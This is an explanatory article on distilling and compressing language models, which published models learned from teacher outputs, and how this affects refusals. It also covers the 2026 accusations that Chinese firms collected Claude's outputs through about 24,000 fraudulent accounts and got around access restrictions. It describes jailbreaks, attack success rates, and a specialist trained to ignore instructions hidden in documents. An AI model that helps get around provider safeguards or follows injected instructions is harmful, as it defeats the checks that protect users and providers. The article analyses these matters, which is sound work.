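# Training and compressing language models with stronger models' outputs: how common it is and what happens to safety

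## What distillation and compression are, and what counts as a safety property

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. Its behavior depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then usually train it further on example prompts with good answers, still by next-token prediction, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

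People once wrote most of those example answers, but other models now write many of them. In *Lecture 7* of a course on refining models after the first stage of training, Lambert defines synthetic data as any training data that another AI model generated at least in part. Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Lambert notes that the word has a technical sense, in which the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, and an everyday sense, in which a weaker model trains on text from a stronger one. Both count as distillation, but they pass on very different amounts of information.

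### One token, two kinds of lesson

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get onto a neighbor's wifi without the password. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the answer has only four possible first words. The numbers are invented.

| First word of the answer | Teacher's probability | Student's target if the teacher happens to write "First" |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" (a refusal) | 0.60 | 0 |
| "First" (instructions) | 0.25 | 1 |
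| "Ask" (advice to talk to the neighbor) | 0.14 | 0 |
| "Why" (a question back) | 0.01 | 0 |

A student trained on the probabilities in the middle column, which researchers call soft labels, learns from this one position that refusal is the most likely opening, that instructions are a real possibility, and that advice is fourteen times as likely as a question. A student trained on the teacher's text gets only one word at this position. One time in four that word is "First", and training then pushes the student toward giving the instructions, though nothing in the text shows that the teacher would usually have refused. With a thousand answers to the same prompt, the word frequencies would be close to the teacher's probabilities. A dataset with one answer per prompt can't provide those frequencies for any particular prompt, although similar prompts can partly compensate.

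Very small probabilities have little effect on training, even as soft labels. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) argued that they are still useful because the ratios between them show how a classifier generalizes. For example, an image classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. To give small probabilities more influence, they raised the "temperature", a setting that flattens the probabilities for both models during training. At temperature 2, the four numbers in the table become roughly 0.44, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.06.

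Using soft labels requires access to the teacher's internal probabilities. A company that distills its own model has this access, but outsiders often have only the outputs (the right-hand column). The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of AI developers. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) separates authorized distillation, which happens inside a company or under a permissive license, from adversarial distillation, which often breaks the teacher's terms of use.

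### From ensembles to Alpaca

The technique began as a way to save memory and time. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) compressed ensembles, groups of models that make a prediction jointly, into single smaller models that could suit devices such as hearing aids. A network with a thousandth of the ensemble's parameters was often just as accurate. Ba and Caruana later described the procedure in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* The large model scores unlabeled data, and the small model is trained on those scores instead of the original labels. They also pointed out that a student that mimics its teacher perfectly makes exactly the same mistakes, which matters for safety.

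Hinton and colleagues gave the method its present name and tested it on handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network, the student, made 146 errors when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when it also matched the large network's soft labels. They then removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected a setting that made it answer "3" too rarely, the student still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s from the large network's soft labels for images of other digits. So removing a subject from the training examples does not always prevent a student from learning it, at least when the student trains on soft labels.

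Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, applied the idea to models that generate text. They trained a large translation model, had it translate the whole training set, and trained a small model on those translations as if people had written them. That last step is ordinary next-word training, so distillation on a teacher's text is the same operation as SFT on a teacher's text. The best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality. It also learned from only a small part of what the teacher could have written. For the German–English pair, the sentence chosen by the teacher's search had on average only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability.

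With the rise of chatbots, researchers then began copying instructions and answers from models. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, and prompted GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, to invent more. They filtered the results automatically and fine-tuned GPT-3 itself on the remaining 52,000 or so instructions, so the teacher and student were the same model. One of the researchers checked 200 items and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 54% of the items were correct in every part. Training on this data still raised GPT-3's score on a test of unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, about one point below an OpenAI model trained on human demonstrations.

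A few months later Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, used a simplified version of this recipe with a stronger teacher, OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They bought 52,000 examples for less than $500 and fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them in three hours, for less than $100. In a blind comparison by five of the researchers, the student won 90 times and the teacher 89. The test was small, its judges had a stake in the result, and it covered tasks such as writing emails, not safety. Still, *Alpaca* showed how cheaply an outsider could copy a commercial model's manner. Datasets have since grown much larger. Lambert puts Alpaca's at about 10 million tokens and OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 set of reasoning examples, at about 10 billion.

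### Pruning and quantization

Distillation trains a student. Two other methods shrink a model that already exists.

Pruning removes parts of a model. A developer can set individual weights that seem to matter least to zero, or cut out whole layers, which speeds up the model more on ordinary hardware but also damages it more. Quantization keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it can run on a good laptop instead of a server.

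Developers often combine the methods. When training a small model from scratch would cost too much, they commonly prune a large model and then distill the original into the pruned version, according to *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026). Kim and Rush (2016) used the opposite order, pruning the student after distillation. Their final student had 13 times fewer parameters than the teacher, with a loss of 0.4 points on a standard translation score.

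Developers distill and compress models to get a cheaper model that behaves like the original. They usually check the result with a test of knowledge, which can mislead. When von Rad and colleagues removed half the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with one popular pruning method, it kept 84% of its score on knowledge tests but only 40% of its score on reasoning. Across the compression methods they tried, good performance did not show that safety, fairness or privacy had survived, so those need separate tests.

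### The safety properties

"Safety" covers several behaviors that can fail separately. For a distilled or compressed model, seven matter most:

- Refusal: the model declines a harmful request because of its training. The opposite fault, over-refusal, is declining harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.
- Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise or reword a harmful request to get past the model's refusals.
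- Fairness. Von Rad and colleagues test whether a model recognizes and disagrees with stereotypes, whether it disparages groups, and whether it shows preferences between them.
- Privacy, which has two sides: handling requests about personal information properly, and not leaking private data when someone fishes for it.
- Truthfulness: avoiding false statements and invented facts, and not agreeing with users merely to please them.
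- Caution in agents. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for instance by running code or sending email. A cautious one turns down harmful tasks, stays within its permissions and checks before doing something it cannot undo.
- Durability under later fine-tuning. Anyone who holds a model's weights can train it further, so refusals that vanish after an afternoon's extra training protect little.

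A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. A model that refuses every request would score perfectly on refusal but be useless, which is why von Rad and colleagues include over-refusal in their safety score.

The most common metric in this field is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers. A lower rate is safer. If a tester sends 200 harmful prompts and the model helps with 30 of them, the ASR is 15%. The tester may send the prompts plainly or wrap them in a jailbreak. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the unaltered prompt as a special case of an attack. A "judge" decides which responses count as help, and it can be a person, a program that searches for certain strings of text, or another language model.

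All these choices affect the ASR. A prompt that succeeds one time in ten on a single try will succeed at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time, so a tester who allows ten tries can report a far higher ASR for the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore consider two ASRs comparable only if both estimate the same quantity and measure it well. They add that most jailbreak studies equate safety with refusal, an assumption that researchers increasingly question.

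### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around the service

When someone uses a commercial model over the internet, the model's weights are only one of the things that can prevent an answer to a harmful request. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes separate models that monitor the inputs and outputs of its Claude models and block harmful content. Some services reroute requests. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that when safeguards on Claude Fable 5 flag a request about cyberattacks or biology, Opus 4.8 handles it instead. Providers also verify accounts and look for suspicious patterns in traffic.

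A student cannot inherit any of this, because it trains on text or probabilities, and a filter that sits outside the teacher is in neither. At most, the filter changes the data the student trains on. If it blocks a request, the distiller gets no answer to train on, or gets a stock message that the student may learn to imitate. If the service switches models, the distiller gets the second model's answer. The filter itself stays with the provider, so even the original model loses it once the weights leave the provider's control. Anthropic says it guards its weights because anyone who obtained them could use its models "without deployment protections".

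Alpaca is a clear example because the same people built the student model and the service. Taori and colleagues filtered their public demo's content with OpenAI's moderation tool, which was separate from the model, and watermarked the outputs. They said users could get around both measures once the weights were released or once people trained their own versions. They later took the demo down, citing its cost and the inadequacy of the filters.

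Refusals, by contrast, come from the teacher's weights and appear in its text and probabilities. A student can learn them if its training data contain them, as the wifi example suggests.

### Losing refusals and never having them

Suppose two students each answer 60 of 100 harmful prompts. The first began as a finished chat model that answered 4 of them, so training on the teacher's data removed most of its refusals. The second began as a base model that answered 75, so its training added a few refusals. Their ASRs are identical, but a developer would need to preserve the first model's existing refusals during training and give the second the safety training it never had.

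Alpaca belongs with the second. LLaMA was a base model, and Taori and colleagues wrote that they had "not designed adequate safety measures" for the student, so it would be wrong to say that distillation removed Alpaca's refusals. Base models also make changes in ASR harder to interpret, because a low ASR can come from incompetence. The GPT-3 that Wang and colleagues tested mostly answered instructions with irrelevant, repetitive text before its fine-tuning. A model like that will also fail to help with a harmful request, so teaching it to follow instructions may raise its ASR without removing any refusals.

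Public claims about distilled models often don't distinguish these cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warned that models distilled without permission were unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, so dangerous capabilities could spread with many protections "stripped out entirely". The Frontier Model Forum likewise wrote that distilled models keep strong coding abilities but learn little, if any, of the source model's safety training. Both claims are plausible, but neither document gives a refusal rate for any student, and "stripped out" is an odd way to describe filters that no student could have had. Eight months later, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) said more carefully that developers had in practice released such models "without proportionally robust safeguards", which places at least part of the responsibility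 on those developers.

To tell the cases apart, a tester needs both the student's ASR and the ASR of the model it started from, measured with the same prompts and judge. It also helps to train a control student in the same way on data from a neutral teacher. If the control loses its refusals too, the cause is probably the extra training rather than anything particular to the teacher.

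## Which published models rely on teacher outputs

Comparing a student with its teacher requires knowing which model was the teacher. For many models with downloadable weights, this information is public but rarely in one place. The best source is the developer's technical report, which often accompanies a release. A good index to these reports is *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a July survey of how leading models use distillation. It was published by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. It is a short teaching article, so it is better for finding the reports than for confirming their contents.

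### Reading a technical report

Model reports usually describe the stages of training in order. Pretraining comes first and produces the base model. Some developers then add mid-training, a shorter stretch with more code, long documents or worked reasoning. SFT follows, and then usually reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training makes successful attempts more likely. Many developers now finish with distillation. Readers can check each stage for any model that wrote the training text or scored the student's answers.

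Searching for the word "distillation" will miss much of the training that relies on teacher outputs. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA uses the word mainly for a late stage in training its 550-billion-parameter model, but the SFT data also include many outputs from other companies' models. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, generated the chat answers. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b generated 3.5 million solutions to programming problems, and two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 generated 3.7 million answers to math problems. NVIDIA names these teachers in separate paragraphs on each subject, so a reader has to read the whole data section to find them. For office tasks such as preparing spreadsheets, NVIDIA took example attempts from "a strong model" that it does not name.

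The word "teacher" can also be misleading. *GLM-5* (2026) calls GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro "stronger teacher models", but Z.ai used them to filter problems for RL, keeping math and science problems that its previous model rarely or never solved and that the stronger models could. GLM-5 then learned from its own attempts at those problems, so the outside models influenced this stage without supplying text to copy. Z.ai is less clear about the SFT data. It produced some of the answers by generating several and keeping the correct ones, but it does not name the model that wrote them.

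A model's teachers are sometimes named only in another developer's documents. Cursor built its coding model Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, so Composer started with whatever Kimi had learned from its teachers. Teacher outputs can also come from reused datasets. About 21,700 of NVIDIA's search examples come from OpenResearcher, a public collection whose creators generated them with gpt-oss-120b.

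A model's answer about who made it is unreliable evidence of whether its developer deliberately trained it on another model's outputs. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) includes an exchange in which DeepSeek-R1, prompted with a science-fiction story, called itself "an AI developed by OpenAI". It could have picked up the wrong name from web pages, without DeepSeek collecting OpenAI's outputs on purpose. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek pretrained the underlying model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on web pages and e-books with no deliberate synthetic data, but some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

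### How DeepSeek made R1-Distill

DeepSeek-R1-Distill is a family of small models that DeepSeek trained to reason like its much larger R1. It is probably the best-known case of distillation from a stronger model. DeepSeek's report gives a more complicated history than the name, which suggests that the finished R1 was the teacher.

DeepSeek began with RL on DeepSeek-V3-Base, rewarding only correct answers and a required format. The resulting model, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. DeepSeek had R1-Zero solve thousands of problems and kept the solutions that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote others to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek trained the base model on this small set to make its reasoning readable, then ran another round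 of RL.

The model that came out of that round wrote most of the distillation data. It answered each reasoning prompt several times, and DeepSeek kept only the correct answers. DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, judged some answers that simple rules could not check. DeepSeek also filtered out reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, which left about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added about 200,000 examples on other subjects, such as writing and translation, some of them reused from DeepSeek-V3's SFT data. It then fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on the combined set.

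| Subject | Examples | Average tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |

The shares in the last column are calculated from the other two columns. The set has about 4.3 billion tokens in total, roughly 430 times as many as Alpaca's.

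DeepSeek collected these examples before R1 went through one more round of RL. Only the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps used the rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. The model that wrote the reasoning examples therefore had not yet had that safety training, and the students, which were trained only with SFT, never had it. They could still have learned some refusals from the general examples, but those make up only 6% of the tokens, and DeepSeek does not report how many contain a refusal. If an R1-Distill model refuses less often than R1, this may be because much of R1's safety training happened after DeepSeek collected the examples, not because distillation lost anything.

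### The published recipes

The table below covers nine models or model families from the Hugging Face survey. Besides the reports already named, it draws on DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). Two models have two rows because they learned from different teachers at different stages. "Probabilities" includes both methods that use the teacher's probability for every possible token and methods that use it only for the token the student wrote.

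| Model | Teacher | Teacher's size | Trained on | Stage | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | Unfinished version of R1, with some data from DeepSeek-V3 | Larger | Text | SFT | Stated in *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Gemma 3 | A large instruction-tuned model | Larger | Probabilities (implied) | After pretraining | Report quoted by Hugging Face |
| Gemma 4 | Not named | Unknown | Unknown | After pretraining | Inferred by Hugging Face |
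| Qwen3, smaller models | A big Qwen3 model | Larger | Probabilities | After pretraining | Report summarized by Hugging Face |
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten specialist versions | Same | Probabilities | After the specialists' training | Stated in *DeepSeek-V4*; size from Hugging Face |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Xiaomi's own specialist models | Not given | Text | SFT | Stated in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* |
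| MiMo-V2-Flash | Specialist versions and the student itself | Same | Probabilities | Last stage | Stated in the same report; size from Hugging Face |
| GLM-5 | Its own versions from earlier stages | Same | Probabilities | Last stage | Stated in *GLM-5* |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, MiniMax and Qwen models | Some larger, some smaller | Text | SFT | Stated in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |
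| Nemotron 3 Ultra | More than ten specialist versions | Same | Probabilities | After RL | Stated in the same report; size from Hugging Face |
| Composer 2.5 | The model itself, given a hint | Same | Probabilities | During RL | Described by Lambert and Hugging Face |

The evidence is weakest for Gemma 4. Hugging Face noticed that Google describes a training recipe similar to Gemma 3's and inferred that it includes some distillation. This inference is reasonable, but it does not identify a teacher.

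Composer 2.5 is the most unusual entry because its distillation involves no second model. Lambert explains that a judge checks the model's attempts at coding tasks for common mistakes. When it finds a mistake, it inserts a hint into the text. The hint changes the model's predictions of the next tokens, and training moves the model's predictions without the hint toward the ones it makes with it, so that the model eventually avoids the mistake unaided.

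### Teachers no larger than their students

Hugging Face pointed out that most teachers in the 2026 recipes are checkpoints (saved versions) of the student's own base model that the developer has trained further in one subject, rather than bigger models. Developers train separate copies because RL on one skill tends to erode others. They can train one copy on math and another on code, then have a single student learn math from the first and code from the second. DeepSeek replaced the mixed-subject RL stage of its earlier recipe with this method.

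The three entries with clearly larger teachers all date from 2025. All five of the 2026 models whose teachers are known learned from versions of themselves in their final training. Hugging Face chose its examples because they use distillation, so they cannot show how common the practice is among all models. Later reports show that the practice has continued. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialist teachers for a 250-billion-parameter model, and *Micius-Flash* (November 2026) describes four. The method is not universal even within one company, since NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) covers one model with four specialist teachers and a second, Lightning, that was trained without this stage.

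A model can depend heavily on these specialists even if none is stronger than it overall. Xiaomi compared MiMo-V2-Flash with its best teacher on each of twelve tests. On five, the best teacher was the student itself before this stage. After this stage, the student scored up to 4.1 points above the best teacher on eight tests and up to 6.3 points below it on the other four. Counting only students of larger models would miss most of the 2026 entries in the table.

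Independent safety checks are harder when a model's teachers are unreleased. Outsiders can test gpt-oss-120b because OpenAI released its weights, but specialist teachers are often internal models. NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Ultra's base model, its finished model and the model that scored its chat answers, but its list of released checkpoints includes none of the specialist teachers. If the finished model has an odd fault, an outsider cannot check which teacher had it first.

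Some of these specialists also teach safety. Xiaomi lists safety alignment among its specialists' subjects, and NVIDIA trained one specialist to ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents that an agent reads, such as résumés and support tickets. Nemotron 3 Ultra's SFT data also include about 135,000 safety examples with answers that a model wrote to fit a set policy. Two-thirds of these examples are machine translations of the English ones. Such models acquire some of their safety behavior through distillation.

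A student can still learn indirectly from a stronger outside model if the specialists that teach it were trained on that model's outputs. NVIDIA made the reasoning specialist for Nemotron 3 Ultra by fine-tuning a copy of the student on about 40 billion tokens, of which DeepSeek's V4 models generated about 37 billion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Nemotron 3 Ultra. The specialist came within a point of DeepSeek-V4-Pro or beat it on five of six reasoning tests. Because the specialist is the same size as the student, anyone who looked only at the last training stage would miss the larger model's contribution.

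The student learned more from the larger model in some subjects than in others. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the specialist scored 32.1, but learning from it raised the student's score only from 25.6 to 26.7. On a test of office work, the student rose from 28.9 to 46.7, close to its teacher's 49.5. But NVIDIA had first fine-tuned the student briefly on text like that used to train the teacher, which for office work came from the unnamed "strong model". Without this step, the student reached only 35.3, so a good part of its gain in office work depended on training directly on an outside model's text.

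Another reason outside teachers mostly supply text, while a developer's own models supply probabilities, is technical. Lambert notes that comparing probabilities token by token normally requires the teacher and student to divide text into the same tokens. Models from one family usually do, but models from different companies often don't. Text from any teacher can be used because the student's own software can divide it into tokens again. As a rule of thumb, the SFT data is the first place to look for outside influence, and the last stage is the first place to look for a developer's own teachers.

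### Model-written text in pretraining

The examples so far concern later training of an existing base model, but some developers also put synthetic data into pretraining, where it can influence the base model. This complicates comparisons between a student and its base model, because the base model may already have been trained on a teacher's outputs.

Microsoft's Phi models are the clearest example. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), synthetic text made up 40% of the pretraining tokens, and web pages rewritten by a model made up another 15%. Ordinary web text made up only 15%, and the rest was code and sources such as books. Abdin and colleagues described GPT-4 as the teacher of the earlier Phi models and reported that Phi-4 surpassed GPT-4 on science and math questions.

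A model can rewrite web pages to get more usable text from the same source, for instance by restating a page more clearly or turning it into questions and answers. The facts come mainly from the page, but the model supplies the wording and sometimes the emphasis. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CC* (Su et al., 2024) describes a dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens built from web pages, including 1.9 trillion tokens (about 30%) written by a model.

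Such a share can't be calculated from the published figures for the newer Nemotron 3 Ultra. NVIDIA reports that web text made up about 49% of the tokens in the first phase of pretraining and 38% in the second, but this category combines filtered human pages with synthetic ones. The report is more specific about smaller datasets. Alibaba's Qwen models wrote questions about facts from Wikipedia, 5.4 million summaries of court cases, and step-by-step reasoning about moral scenarios. The moral reasoning data is directly relevant to safety because Alibaba's models helped train NVIDIA's model to reason about right and wrong before SFT began.

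NVIDIA tested several of these additions on other models in the Nemotron family, and some had large effects. Adding the legal datasets raised the average score on a legal test from 64.6 to 74.7. Adding synthetic questions modeled on the training portions of public tests raised the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9. The second result is harder to interpret because, although NVIDIA excluded the test questions, training on similar ones may improve a score more than it improves general ability.

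Other developers use much less synthetic data, or report less about it. Xiaomi pretrained MiMo-V2-Flash on 27 trillion tokens. Synthetic reasoning data made up about 5% of the tokens between 22 and 26 trillion, which is about 200 billion tokens, or less than 1% of the total. Xiaomi gives no figure for synthetic text in the first 22 trillion. Z.ai tried to keep AI-generated text out of GLM-5's math and science pretraining data. In mid-training, it added synthetic examples of agents doing tasks, but it does not report their share.

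DeepSeek filtered mass-produced text out of the web data for DeepSeek-V4 to avoid model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on model-written text gradually lose variety and rare facts. Lambert considers this worry outdated for developers who mix in human text, use several teachers and filter carefully. Such filters are unlikely to catch everything. DeepSeek added no synthetic data deliberately when training DeepSeek-V3-Base, but the model still learned from web pages containing many answers from OpenAI's models. When a developer reports using no synthetic data, it can only mean that it added none on purpose.

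### Why these reports do not give an overall share

These documents can't show what proportion of all language models, or of all training data, depends on teachers. Hugging Face's survey is a list of examples, and the developers in it are unusually open.

Closed models are the biggest obstacle. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models without releasing the weights, and they rarely describe their data sources in as much detail as NVIDIA does. Having the weights would not settle the matter, because they contain no record of who wrote each training example. Outsiders can look for signs of another model in a closed model's answers, but these signs are hard to interpret, as R1's mistake about its maker shows, and they don't give a percentage.

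Anyone counting these models would also need to specify how they measure reliance on teacher outputs. Model-written reasoning examples make up about three-quarters of the SFT set that DeepSeek used for R1, but the whole set is only about 0.03% as large as the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pretrained R1's base model. That small share can still have a large effect, because SFT strongly influences how a model answers.

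Lambert's estimate by training stage may be more useful than a single percentage, although it is one expert's judgment and not a count. He says synthetic answers have "largely won" over human ones in SFT data. The picture is mixed for data about which of two answers people prefer, and leading companies still treat human judgments as a competitive advantage. Z.ai used answers written by human experts late in GLM-5's training because it found that models trained only on model-written answers drift toward a wordy, formulaic style.

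## Undeclared use of commercial models' outputs

Developers choose which teachers to name in their technical reports. Since February 2026, Anthropic and the American government have between them accused eight Chinese companies of secretly training on the outputs of American commercial models. NVIDIA disclosed that its Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from models made by four of the accused companies: DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba. If the accusations are true, Nemotron 3 Ultra may have indirectly picked up some of Claude's or GPT's habits from those models.

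No one outside the accused companies can see the whole process. A provider such as Anthropic can see the requests sent to its models, but usually not what the sender does with the answers. Other outsiders can examine a finished model, but not the requests. Most of the evidence so far comes from providers.

### Anthropic's counts

In its February report, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses, request details and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same activity. It said the request details led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

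Two other American developers made similar complaints that month. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect outputs, according to Just Security. Google cited an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, Lawfare reported.

Anthropic then accused Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. In a letter to two senators dated June 10, it attributed 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba. They had used almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to a Reuters story in The Standard. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report that covers seven companies, gives much larger figures. The daily averages in the table are calculated from the report's totals.

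| Company | February report | September report | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not covered | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not covered | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
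| Xiaomi | Not covered | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | | |
| SenseTime | Not covered | No figure | | |

All these figures are minimums. The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, four-fifths of them Alibaba's. The two Alibaba counts overlap in May and early June, so they can't be added. Even if the September count includes every exchange in the June letter, it has at least 122 million more. If those all came after June 5, Alibaba averaged about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the letter. Either Alibaba more than tripled its pace after Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed.

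Anthropic has an interest in making these accusations. It competes with the accused companies, and its February report used the findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. But only Anthropic has the logs, and its claims are specific enough for the companies to dispute in detail.

### Why an exchange is not a training example

An exchange is presumably one request to Claude and one reply. The counts are a poor measure of how much text ended up in anyone's training data, because the accused companies also used Claude for other things.

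Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded customers' requests for its Kimi models to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers, almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. DeepSeek did the same with selected requests. Z.ai sent more than 3 million requests in ten days in June, most of them to clean up text it had already collected. Xiaomi had Claude grade answers as well as write them, and Alibaba used Claude to help build training software. Grades can also influence a student model, just as outside models influenced GLM-5 by choosing problems for it.

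Even when a company wants the text, many exchanges may go into one example. An agent working on a programming task calls the model again after each step. If a typical task took 50 calls, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cover about 3 million tasks, and filtering would reduce that number. DeepSeek's SFT set for R1 had about 800,000 examples, and Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, puts such datasets at around a million prompts. Alibaba therefore had more than enough exchanges for an SFT set, but we can't tell from their number how large a set it made.

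The counts can also be too low. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Those conversations appear in the provider's logs under the original users rather than under SenseTime.

The best evidence that companies trained models on Claude's outputs comes from what they asked Claude to do. Anthropic says SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and then start and monitor training runs, so in this case Anthropic could see some of the training itself. It also says Alibaba turned Claude's answers into supervised fine-tuning data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it does not publish the records behind that conclusion.

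The forwarded requests also raise a privacy problem, because they contained names, email addresses, company data and, in some cases, working passwords. Anthropic thinks the customers probably did not know where their data was going. A student model trained on these exchanges could memorize some of that information and repeat it, so anyone who uses such a model as a teacher has a reason to test it for leaks of personal data.

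### The American government's advisory

On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". All of these companies except StepFun also appear in Anthropic's reports. The agencies did not name Xiaomi or SenseTime.

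The agencies' strongest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop models, rather than a supplement. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the scale of collection does not show how much a model depends on the collected outputs. "Billions of tokens" is enough for an SFT set like R1's, which had 4.3 billion, but the figure does not show what role distillation played in pretraining or in the RL after SFT. The figures are compatible with the narrower claim that distillation is central to one stage of training.

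The agencies say that DeepSeek used twelve American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Most of those models had not yet come out when DeepSeek first released V3 and R1, but DeepSeek later updated both, so the names "V3" and "R1" could refer to several versions.

| DeepSeek version | Released | Listed teachers released since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
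| R1 | January 2025 | None |
| V3-0324 | March 2025 | Claude 3.7 |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The table leaves out "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which are not names OpenAI used. The agencies may have meant GPT-4o mini, from 2024, or the small versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

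A release date shows only that a teacher was available, and Claude Sonnet 4 came out just six days before R1-0528. The agencies' full list makes sense only if "V3" includes V3.2. Even then, Anthropic did not release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025, so DeepSeek could not have used it by mid-2025. Either the agencies' dates or their list must be partly wrong.

The original R1-Distill models learned from an unfinished version of R1 in January 2025, before any of the Claude, Gemini or Grok models on the list came out. So if they refuse fewer harmful requests than Claude does, the reason can't be that they learned refusals from those models and then lost them. DeepSeek-V3.2, which NVIDIA used as a teacher, came out after every model on the list and could have learned from any of them.

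### The replies

The accused companies have said very little. None of the three companies Anthropic named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. Stan (2026) knew of no company that had answered the US advisory's specific claims two days after it was issued (*China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

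The Chinese government has replied several times. Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, reported that the Foreign Ministry said the country's AI came from "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, by Chen and Li (2026) in the state-run Global Times, reported that the Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including in the United States, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The article also said that the advisory provided no evidence.

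These answers fit together poorly, because whether distillation is normal doesn't matter if Chinese companies did not distill American models. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce made both arguments in a July statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), saying that the accusations lacked any actual evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

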